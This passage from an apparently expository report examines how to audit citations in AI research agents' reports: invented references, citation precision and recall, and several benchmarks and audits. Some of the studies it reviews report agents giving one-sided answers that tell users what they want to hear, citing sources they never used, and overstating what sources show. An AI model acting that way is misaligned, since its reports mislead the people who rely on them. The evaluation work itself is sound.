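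The code copies database records unchanged, so any errors in them remain, and a fake paper in the database will produce a fake reference. The model can also attach the wrong label or misdescribe a real paper, and checking that the paper exists won't reveal either mistake.

General-purpose models with web search make more mistakes in the details. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash by giving them the titles and author names of 931 real papers and asking for complete references. Only 50.9% of the references were correct in every detail. Most of the errors were omissions, and the models invented just 1.8% of the details. They got 92.7% of the details right for famous papers but only 65.0% for recent ones, so they seem to rely on memory even when they can search. Having them revise each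 reference against an official record raised the share of fully correct references to 78.3%.

For deep-research agents, the best available figures concern web addresses. Rao and colleagues examined reports that 10 systems had written for a benchmark of 100 research questions:

| System (2025) | Addresses checked | Apparently invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
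| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Eight models with ordinary web search | 7,839 | 4.8% | 2.0% |

The two agents had a combined rate of invented links of 10.7%, but this mostly reflects Gemini, which supplied nearly three quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent did slightly better than the average ordinary search model, so deep research doesn't necessarily produce more invented links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may have been restricted to addresses it had visited, though they couldn't confirm this from outside. They describe their rates as a lower bound, which is doubtful because a real page counts as invented if it has disappeared and the Wayback Machine never archived it. A cited work may also exist even if its address is invented, because the model may have got only the link wrong.

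Many of these faults are easy to repair. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of confirmed broken addresses fell below 1% for all three, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mainly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

### Invented references in published papers

Invented references have also spread into the literature that agents search. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science, law and humanities) and PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles). They first searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic works and to repair badly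 extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked up in Google Scholar.

They did not treat every remaining reference as an invention, because some references had also failed to match in papers from before ChatGPT. That earlier failure rate was stable until late 2022, so they used it as a baseline and counted only the increase. In simplified form:

estimated inventions = number of references × (current unmatched rate − unmatched rate before ChatGPT)

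By August 2025 the increase had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trends continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 invented references in the four archives in 2025.

They call this estimate conservative because they check only titles and allow small differences in spelling. A real title with invented authors passes, and so does an untraceable title if enough other papers cite it. But the estimate would be too high if something else made references harder to match after 2022, such as more citations of very new papers. The rate was higher in papers whose language showed more signs of AI use, which suggests that language models are a major cause, but the method can't identify which individual references they invented.

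An audit of PubMed Central by Topaz and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025, according to Tay's summary. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive implies roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, assuming about 51 references per paper. Much of the gap may come from what each team could check. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) explains that the *Lancet* team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it would have missed fabricated references that had neither. Both audits found that the problem is growing. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026.

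Editorial checks stop few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed bioRxiv papers into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. An agent can therefore cite a nonexistent work by copying a reference from a genuine paper.

### How PDF extraction produced a rate of 17%

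The first version of İlter's audit, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in the 50 surveys could not be resolved to any digital object, and presented this as evidence that invented references were endemic. After a reader asked how the figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of errors, İlter rechecked the data and withdrew the figure in November 2026.

The program read the references from PDF files. When the extraction lost the space after a DOI, the program treated the text that followed as part of the DOI, and the lookup failed. Of the 154 citations it labelled as broken links, 116 had this extra text and 33 were missing their endings. Titles that had lost their spaces didn't match the databases either. Some of the "citations" were apparently fragments of tables and captions. The program extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers.

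For the second version, İlter read the references from the files that the authors had used to produce their PDFs. Here is what became of the 939 supposed phantoms:

| What the re-audit found | Number |
|---|---|
| The cited work exists, confirmed automatically | 652 |
| Real work with a wrong identifier, non-academic source, or not checked | 42 |
| Reviewed by hand, none fabricated | 37 |
| No corresponding entry in the paper's reference list | 208 |

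None of them was a fabricated reference. The new audit did find 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references (0.14%). Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first version had extracted nothing.

The automatic part of the new audit was also poor at finding fabricated references. It classed 49 references as not found or as having an identifier that belonged to another work, but only five of the 13 fabrications were among them. It classed the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. Comparing authors identified only two of the nine chimeric references, since searching for a distorted title often failed to find the real paper. Reading the entries worked better, as one listed its author as "The AI Guy".

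The corrected rate is uncertain, though not by enough to bring it anywhere near 17%. İlter gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%, but the formula treats references as independent, and 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. A different set of 50 surveys could easily give a rate outside that range. İlter reviewed the verdicts, which an AI assistant helped prepare, but no second person checked them. The program also accepted 8,645 references without comparing their authors, so a real title with invented authors could have passed.

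### Automatic checkers

A checking tool can miss an invented reference or wrongly flag a genuine one. In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had verified by hand that 71 were sound and 33 had problems, including wrong titles, wrong identifiers and works they could not trace.

| Tool | Problem references missed (of 33) | False alarms (of 71) |
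|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

The two tools that missed the fewest invented references also wrongly flagged about half of the sound ones. If a report has 60 references and two are invented, then at RefChecker's error rates a person would have to look up about 31 references to find those two. This saves some work, but a flag is not enough to accuse anyone of fabrication. The test was small, and the results depend on how well the tools can read each document, so their ranking might change with other material.

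The *CiteAudit* benchmark is much larger and shows how strongly the results depend on the test material. Its first set contains 3,586 genuine references from clean bibliographic records and 2,500 fakes made by altering real ones. The second contains 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones collected from real manuscripts and scholarly records. These are the results for five of the eight checkers, as percentages:

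| Checker | Fakes missed, generated set | False alarms, generated set | Fakes missed, real-world set | False alarms, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit*'s own tool | 2.9% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.8% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.6% | 0% | 21.6% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero | 27.6% | 17.4% | 27.6% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 93.8% | 25.3% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the clean references as fake, but 1,379 of those from real documents, which often have missing or untidy details. The benchmark's creators argue that their generated fakes are realistic because GPTZero missed the same share of fakes in both sets. But GPTZero's false alarms rose from 17% on the clean set to 47% on the set from real documents, so the genuine references in the clean set are easier to judge. The creators' own tool got the best results, so an independent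 test would be more convincing.

Invented works are easier to detect than altered details in real ones. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that retrieves the real publication closest to a reference, then has a language model compare the two. On 792 physics references, its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 98.3 out of 100 for fabricated works and 81.7 for real works with altered details. Scores would probably be lower on reports about business or public policy, because the fakes came from a single language model and 85% of the original references were to arXiv papers, which are easy to look up.

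Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is less reliable. In Khajavi and colleagues' test, the best general model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and worked examples, sorted references into three classes with 83% accuracy. Xu and colleagues gave 13 older models 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid. The models were right only 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. One model, ERNIE, caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones.

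Manual checking after an automatic search is slow but necessary. When Xu and colleagues ran their tool on 2.2 million citations in published papers, it flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants spent about a month reviewing these and found that 1,301 were valid, 490 were non-academic sources such as websites, and 739 were invalid. The team also checked 400 of the citations that the tool had accepted and found no errors. That sample is too small to be very reassuring, because the error rate could still be up to about 0.7%, or some 16,000 missed citations. For a single report with 60 references, a person can look up all of them, including those the tool accepts.

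## Checking that each source supports its claim

A source can exist, have a working link and cover the right topic without supporting the claim that cites it, so someone has to read the source and compare it with the claim. This takes longer than looking up titles. It also involves more judgement, so two careful teams can score the same report quite differently.

### The procedure

1. Split the report into claims. The usual unit is the sentence, but "The limits cut injuries by 12% and cost less than speed bumps" makes two claims, and a source may support only one of them. Replace words like "it" and "there" with what they refer to, because the judge will see the sentence by itself. Drop sentences that assert nothing. A judge prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which presents a method for training research agents, offers a workable rule. A sentence needs a citation if it introduces a concrete fact,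 number, comparison or attribution, but not if it only restates the question or sums up claims that already have citations.
2. Decide which citations belong to which claims. A citation at the end of a paragraph may cover the whole paragraph or only its last sentence. Choose a rule before starting and use it for every report.
3. Fetch the full text of each source. Some will not open. In an audit of AI search tools, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, could not extract text from about 15% of the cited addresses. For scholarly reports the share can be higher: of the real papers that agents cited in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), 37% were closed or paywalled. Record these as "could not check".
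4. Judge whether the source, by itself, is enough to back the claim. The verdict can be full support, partial support, no support or contradiction. Ask the judge to quote the passage it relied on, so that a second person can confirm the verdict quickly.

Checking every claim in a long report takes a lot of work. In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, the judge requests verification only for claims that could affect its verdict. The checker tries the cited addresses first, then runs a limited search if those aren't enough. This is sensible for choosing between two reports, but it can't show what share of a report's citations support their claims, because the checked claims are not a random sample. A tester can estimate that share by checking 100 citations drawn at random, which gives a figure accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

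### Precision and recall

Citation precision and citation recall sum up the verdicts. As formulas, they are:

citation precision = citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations

citation recall = claims fully supported by the sources cited for them ÷ all claims

Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. If a report makes fifty claims and its only citation is correct, its precision is 100% but its recall is 2%.

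The standard automatic versions come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built for long-form answers to factual questions. They used a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Their rules for a claim and the passages it cites are:

- The claim has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, read together, imply it. Otherwise its recall is 0.
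- A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not imply the claim and the remaining passages still do without it.
- A citation has a precision of 1 if the claim's recall is 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise its precision is 0.

These rules allow sources to support a claim jointly. Suppose a report cites one study of Leeds and one of Bristol for the claim that injuries fell in both cities. Neither study supports the whole claim alone, so the simple formula gives a precision of 0 out of 2, although the claim is well sourced. ALCE gives both citations full credit. It is stricter when a claim slightly overstates its sources, because every citation attached to that claim then scores zero, even one that supports most of it.

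Gao and colleagues found that the automatic verdicts matched human labels for 85.1% of recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions. Precision was harder to judge partly because the model could not recognise partial support. The scoring rule can also change precision considerably. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), precision for one set of GPT-3.5 answers was 39.5% under ALCE's rule and 72.3% under a revised one, while recall hardly changed (23.7% and 26.1%).

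Later benchmarks define the same terms differently. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark that counts partial support towards precision but not recall. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, a citation passes if the source supports some of the claim's key points. A precision of 80% under either rule could be much lower if the sources had to support the whole claim.

### A worked example

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues organise the verdicts in two tables, each with a row for every claim and a column for every listed source. The first table marks which sources each claim cites, and the second marks which sources support it, whether or not the claim cites them.

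Take an invented report with ten claims and five references, A to E. D is a real work that the checker can't open, and E does not exist. Condensed into one list, the two tables are:

| Claim | Sources it cites | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | A | A |
| 3 | B | B |
| 4 | B, C | B |
| 5 | C | none |
| 6 | C | B |
| 7 | D | unknown |
| 8 | E | none |
| 9 | none | A |
| 10 | none | none |

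There are nine citations, because claim 4 has two and claims 9 and 10 have none. The same report can then receive any of these scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| References that exist | A, B, C and D, out of 5 | 80% |
| Openable citations that hold | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Citation precision | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Citation recall | claims 1 to 4, out of 10 | 40% |
| Claims backed by some listed source | claims 1 to 4, 6 and 9, out of 10 | 60% |

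The difference between 57% and 44% comes entirely from the citations of D and E. Leaving out D is defensible, because it might support claim 7. If it does, precision is 5 out of 9 (56%) and recall is 50%, so an honest evaluator would report both ends of the range. But E has to be counted, because a work that doesn't exist can't support anything. Rao and colleagues point out that benchmarks will give scores that are too high if they measure support without first checking whether the addresses are real.

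An editor could close the gap between 40% and 60% without new research by changing claim 6's citation from C to B and adding a citation of A to claim 9. Precision and recall would then each rise to 60%. For claims 5, 8 and 10, the writer has to find a source or delete the claim.

### Working links, unsupported claims

In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC applied a procedure of this kind to 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*. Each model used web search to write cited reports on questions from a pool of 130. Ordinary code then extracted every claim-link pair. Each pair went through three checks: whether the link worked, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. An LLM judge did the last two. A claim failed the third check, a form of citation precision, if the page contradicted the facts, did not contain them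 or left the judge uncertain.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
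| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had more than 94% working links and more than 80% relevant pages, but only 39% to 77% of their claims passed the third check. A reader who clicks a few links and skims the pages is unlikely to notice the claims that failed.

The method may make the scores too low, mainly because of its rule for assigning citations. When a link appears at the end of a passage, the code applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no citation. For example, a paragraph might read "The town lowered its limit in 2019. Shopkeepers objected. Injuries then fell by 12%", followed by a link to a study of injuries. If the study doesn't mention the shopkeepers or the date, the rule counts one supported pair and two unsupported ones. A reader who took the link to cover only the last sentence would count one correct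 citation and two claims with no citation. The rule therefore counts missing citations as wrong ones. It also produces the pattern in the table, because neighbouring sentences are usually on the same topic as the source.

The size of this effect depends on how many pairs the rule created, which the paper doesn't report:

measured score = (1 − s) × support for directly cited sentences + s × support for sentences that inherited a citation

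Here s is the share of pairs in which the sentence inherited its citation. If s were one third and the sources supported 20% of those sentences, GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% would mean that sources supported 62% of its directly cited sentences. The same assumptions would give Claude Opus 4.5 an impossible 105%, so they can't hold for every model. But some of the difference between models could come from where they place their links.

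The judge may also have seen too little of each source. For the relevance check, Onweller and colleagues cut the page off after 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't mention a limit for the support check. If the same one applied, the judge would have counted any fact further down the page as absent, which would have lowered scores most for reports that cite long documents. A tester can measure the effect by running the failed pairs again with the full text.

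The samples are also smaller than they seem. A model's success rate is the share of questions for which it produced a report with valid citations. All the published rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which fits 30 questions per model rather than 130. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

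A comparison with another benchmark suggests how much such choices matter. Rao and colleagues cite results from FACT, an earlier test of whether cited pages support the claims attached to them. Those results range from 78% for OpenAI's deep-research agent to 94% for Claude with search. The two benchmarks used different models and questions, so their figures don't contradict each other, but neither set gives a general failure rate for AI citations.

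### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. These are the shares of claims that passed the support check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
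| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The paper describes the average decline as 42%, but it is 42 percentage points. In relative terms, GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its original score and Opus lost 28%. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, saying that a model with more sources to combine more often mixes up which fact came from which source.

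No sample sizes are given for this experiment. The Opus percentages at 10, 50 and 70 calls could come from as few as 39, 49 and 47 pairs respectively, which would mean a sampling error of about 14 points in either direction. Its 80.0% at two calls could come from just five pairs. The steady decline over seven settings makes pure chance less likely, but the size of the fall for Opus is very uncertain. GPT-5.4's 62-point fall is much too large to be ordinary sampling error, but if the pairs came from only a few reports, it may reflect the particular questions those reports covered.

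Causes other than overload could also explain the result. An agent that has read more is likely to write a longer report with more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. It may also write longer passages before each link, which would create more inherited citations. A tester could separate these explanations by counting only directly cited sentences and comparing reports of equal length. Until someone does, the experiment justifies checking deeper reports more carefully but gives only weak support for limiting an agent's searches.

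### The DeepTRACE audit

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues looked at a wider range of faults. In an earlier study, they had watched people use AI search tools and collected 16 common complaints. In DeepTRACE, they turned these into eight measures. On 27 August 2025, they reported how nine public services did on 303 questions. 168 were on contested issues, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

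Two measures apply only to the contested questions. An answer is one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against the view implied in the question. A one-sided answer is overconfident if an LLM judge rates the confidence of its tone 5 out of 5. A third measure is the share of an answer's statements that help answer the question.

The other five measures use the two tables. Uncited sources are those that the report lists but never cites. Unsupported statements are relevant statements that no listed source supports. Source necessity is the share of listed sources in the smallest set that would still cover every supported statement. The last two are:

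citation accuracy = pairs marked in both tables ÷ pairs marked in the citation table

citation thoroughness = pairs marked in both tables ÷ pairs marked in the support table

In the worked example, thoroughness is 4 out of 6, or 67%. Accuracy is 57% rather than 44%, because DeepTRACE leaves out sources it can't read. These are the results for the five deep-research services:

| Measure | GPT-5 | YouChat | Perplexity | Copilot | Gemini |
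|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | 54.7% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 94.8% | 80.1% |
| Overconfident answers | 15.2% | 19.6% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| Relevant statements | 87.5% | 45.5% | 22.5% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| Uncited sources | 0.0% | 66.3% | 57.5% | 32.6% | 14.5% |
| Unsupported statements | 12.5% | 74.6% | 97.5% | 90.2% | 53.6% |
| Source necessity | 87.5% | 63.2% | 5.5% | 31.2% | 33.1% |
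| Citation accuracy | 79.1% | 72.3% | 58.0% | 62.1% | 50.3% |
| Citation thoroughness | 87.5% | 83.5% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 27.1% |

GPT-5's citation accuracy was only 31.4% with ordinary web search, compared with 79.1% in deep-research mode. Listing many sources did not guarantee good support. YouChat listed an average of 57 sources per answer but cited only a third of them, and three quarters of its relevant statements were not supported by any listed source.

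Deep research made answers less overconfident but did not make them balanced. Perplexity's ordinary search gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the contested questions, nearly always in a very confident tone. Its deep-research mode was still one-sided 63.1% of the time, though rarely overconfident. GPT-5's agent argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and against a ban when asked why it should not. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues regard this as telling users what they want to hear. But the questions ask for one side's reasons, so some of these answers did what the user requested. The measure is also crude, since a single opposing statement makes an answer count as balanced. GPT-5's answers averaged 142 statements and Gemini's averaged 24, so GPT-5's had far more chances to include one.

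The support figures should be treated with caution, partly because the judge sometimes disagreed with people. On 100 pairs that people also checked, its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.62. If half the pairs were supported and the judge's errors went equally in both directions, the judge and the people would have agreed on 81% of them. That is accurate enough to separate scores of 79% and 31%, but not 58% and 62%. The judge's prompt also allowed a verdict of partial support, but the table records only yes or no, so the scores depend on how partial verdicts were counted.

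Several of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and 58% of the citations, or three to four per answer, were accurate. But only about seven of the 30 statements were judged relevant, and 97.5% of those had no support, which leaves far less than one supported relevant statement per answer. Both results can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge classed as irrelevant, but the judge was told that a sentence with a citation is almost always relevant. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table and 40.3% in its text.

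Filling in the support table completely would also have taken far more work than the paper reports. Each GPT-5 report has about 142 statements and 18 sources, so checking every statement against every source takes some 2,600 checks, or nearly 800,000 for all 303 questions. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report around 80,000 in total for their experiments. If they checked only some of the pairs, they would have missed some support and overstated the rates of unsupported statements. The design of the two tables is sound and easy to reuse, but the audit's scores are a poor basis for ranking the services.

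### Whether the system used the source

A source can support a claim without being where the system got it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the source also influenced what the system wrote. In the paper's example, a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document. The sentence and citation are the same whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from training and then looked for a document that agrees. The paper calls the second case post-rationalisation.

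Some systems add all their citations after writing the text, as Anthropic's does with its citation agent. Others write the text and citations together. Wallat and colleagues tested whether one of these, Command R+, attaches citations superficially.

1. The model answered questions using five retrieved documents and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that had a citation, typically two to four word fragments long, and added it to the end of a different document.
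3. The model answered again with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers counted how often it now cited the altered document for that phrase.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was a random one, in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These results show that matching words can be enough to attract a citation, in one model from 2024. They don't show that more than half of AI citations are post-rationalised, as many writers have concluded from the 57% figure. The researchers had deliberately planted a matching phrase in a plausible document to attract a citation, and the model may also have taken the answer from one document and then added a second that contained the same words.

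Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured something closer to the ordinary rate at which models cite sources they didn't use. They changed a number or date throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value must have got it from memory. One model wrote 1967 when the passages gave that date for the first iPhone, so it was using its sources. But when the passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, it still wrote 1977 and cited passages that no longer contained that date.

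Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. The rate depended on how far the researchers changed the value, because it is reasonable to reject an absurd date. When they changed dates by only two to five years, the rate was 4.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 8.5% for one with 14 billion. An earlier version of the test gave rates up to several times as high, because the researchers edited the passages' text but left the original dates in the titles. These models answered short factual questions from five passages, so we can't assume the figures hold for a large agent writing a long report.

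Abbas and colleagues also conclude that support checks cannot detect claims a model wrote from memory. For ordinary citations this is true by definition, since a source that supports the claim will pass whether or not the model used it. Their experiment is weaker evidence, because the altered passages no longer contained the original value and a competent checker should have noticed the mismatch with the claim. The small language models they used as checkers did no better than chance, which mainly shows that those models are poor at comparing numbers.

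A correct citation is useful to someone who only wants to verify a statement, even if the system found the source after writing the statement. Whether the system actually used the source matters more when the report's conclusion depends on having weighed the evidence. An agent that writes from memory and then searches for agreement will tend to find it, and its citations won't show what the other sources contained. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explains that nobody can tell from the finished text alone whether the agent used a source. Readers can rule out some use by checking a log of the agent's actions, because an agent that never opened a page can't have used more of it than the search results displayed.

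### Newer systems and overstated claims

Logs of this kind exist for two recent models. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports that, on one set of 65 research questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. For the rest, the models relied on search results. Luna usually received an extract of about 585 characters, which may contain a study's main finding but is unlikely to include its limitations.

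The paper is mainly about claims that go further than the evidence. One report stated that a method for training models on data held by separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data while strictly preserving privacy. The cited documents showed that the method only reduces the problem and that attacks on privacy remain possible. A yes-or-no check could easily pass a milder overstatement, because at least one source would partly support it.

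To measure overstatement, Singha Roy and colleagues extract each report's main conclusions. One agent then searches all the cited documents for evidence in favour of a conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge compares the conclusion with everything they found and scores it from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). These are the results for the 65 questions, published in October 2026:

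| System | Materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

These percentages come from checking only a report's conclusions, each against all of its sources, so they are not comparable with citation precision. They also depend on a strict judge. A person who scored 73 of the claims agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts of material overstatement. Two people scoring the same claims also often differed, though usually by one point. The large gap between Gemini and the others is therefore more trustworthy than any single figure.

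Other recent results also suggest that unsupported claims remain a problem even after invented references have become rare. In the study of paywalled papers, five of the seven agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, invented no references. But when these two extracted measurements of how strongly proteins bind calcium, only 39.9% of Opus's values and 37.1% of GPT-5.5's were correct. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether six systems exaggerate how closely a paper matches a research question, even when given the paper. Independent checks rejected 26 of their 38 claims of a close match. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. The sample is small, but it shows that a separate checking step can remove many errors even when the same model performs it.

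Reading the full sources also helps. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports with the full text of the documents they had cited. This alone made only a modest difference, as did telling the models to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. Doing both cut the share of materially overstated claims from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The main conclusions often stayed the same, but the new reports dropped words like "definitively" and added the missing conditions.

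## Checking that the claims are true and the sources sound

A support check compares a claim only with the sources cited for it. It therefore passes a false claim if the source contains the same mistake, and fails a true claim that has no citation. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a false claim that would pass. An AI report stated that some researchers train special models to evaluate long texts, and cited a paper that credits an earlier work with such a model. The cited paper supported the claim, but the earlier work had used existing language models as judges and had not trained any. To find the mistake, a checker had to read a paper that the report did not cite.

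### Searching beyond the report's own sources

1. Choose the claims. A report can contain hundreds, and Huang and colleagues found that a single difficult one can take hours. They rated each claim by how much the report's conclusion depends on it, then sampled mostly from the top two of five levels. They also favoured claims that an automatic checker doubted. This finds serious errors efficiently but doesn't give an overall error rate.
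2. Search for evidence on both sides, including sources the report does not cite. A search that repeats the claim's own wording will mostly return pages that agree with it.
3. Read the relevant documents and not just the extracts in the search results.
4. Record a verdict, the evidence for it and the date of the check.

The verdicts below follow Huang and colleagues' definitions:

| Verdict | When it applies |
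|---|---|
| Supported | Sources back every part of the sentence, and no equally credible source contradicts any part |
| Contradicted | A reliable source refutes at least one part, and no equally strong evidence supports that part |
| Inconclusive | Evidence for some part is missing, weak or in unresolved conflict |
| Not checkable | The sentence is an opinion, a prediction, a question or a heading |

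A sentence gets the worst verdict given to any of its claims. One report correctly listed the question sets used to test a research agent but labelled a single-step set as multi-step, so the whole sentence counted as contradicted. Error rates will therefore look worse per sentence than per claim.

The label "inconclusive" is too broad for disputed claims because it covers both a lack of evidence and a conflict between good studies. When good studies conflict, the report should describe the disagreement, and a sentence that does so accurately is fully supported. Agents often leave the disagreement out, as the one-sided answers in the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues showed.

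Claims that depend on changing evidence need to be judged as of a particular date. SciFact, a collection of labelled scientific claims, lists as true the claim that drugs for attention deficit disorder do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Huang and colleagues point out that 2024 research with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The newer work also covers milder outcomes such as high blood pressure, so it doesn't refute the original finding about acute events. But a report that cited only the older study as proof that the drugs are safe for the heart would be out of date.

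Claims that nobody can verify are not necessarily false, and how a tester counts them can change a system's score considerably.

### Results from fresh searches

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, automated the search. Their program splits a report into segments and extracts statements with checkable details such as numbers, dates and names, whether or not they have citations. An agent running on GPT-5 Mini then searches the web for each statement and labels it right, wrong or unknown. The published score is the share labelled right. The team tested 100 reports from each of nine services, nearly all collected in August and September 2025. The figures for seven of them are below, with the last three columns calculated from the published averages:

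| Service | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Right, leaving out unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 58 | 82.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 76.6% | 4.8% | 18.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek | 25 | 76.4% | 7.2% | 16.3% | 91.4% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 76.2% | 5.9% | 17.9% | 92.8% |
| Grok 4 | 47 | 61.8% | 11.5% | 26.7% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 60.7% | 10.8% | 28.5% | 85.0% |
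| Perplexity | 61 | 58.9% | 14.8% | 26.2% | 79.9% |

Every service had more unknown statements than wrong ones. Counting the unknown statements as failures penalises a report for using paywalled sources, while leaving them out rewards it for making claims too obscure to check. It is better to publish the shares of correct, wrong and unknown statements.

Four experts also labelled 80 of the statements, and the program's labels matched theirs on 73%. An expert with help from GPT-5.2 then re-examined 20 of the disagreements and judged the program right in 14, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from human error. But re-examining only disagreements can't reveal statements that the program and the experts both got wrong. Another weakness is that a fresh search may return the page that misled the report's agent, or other pages that repeat the mistake.

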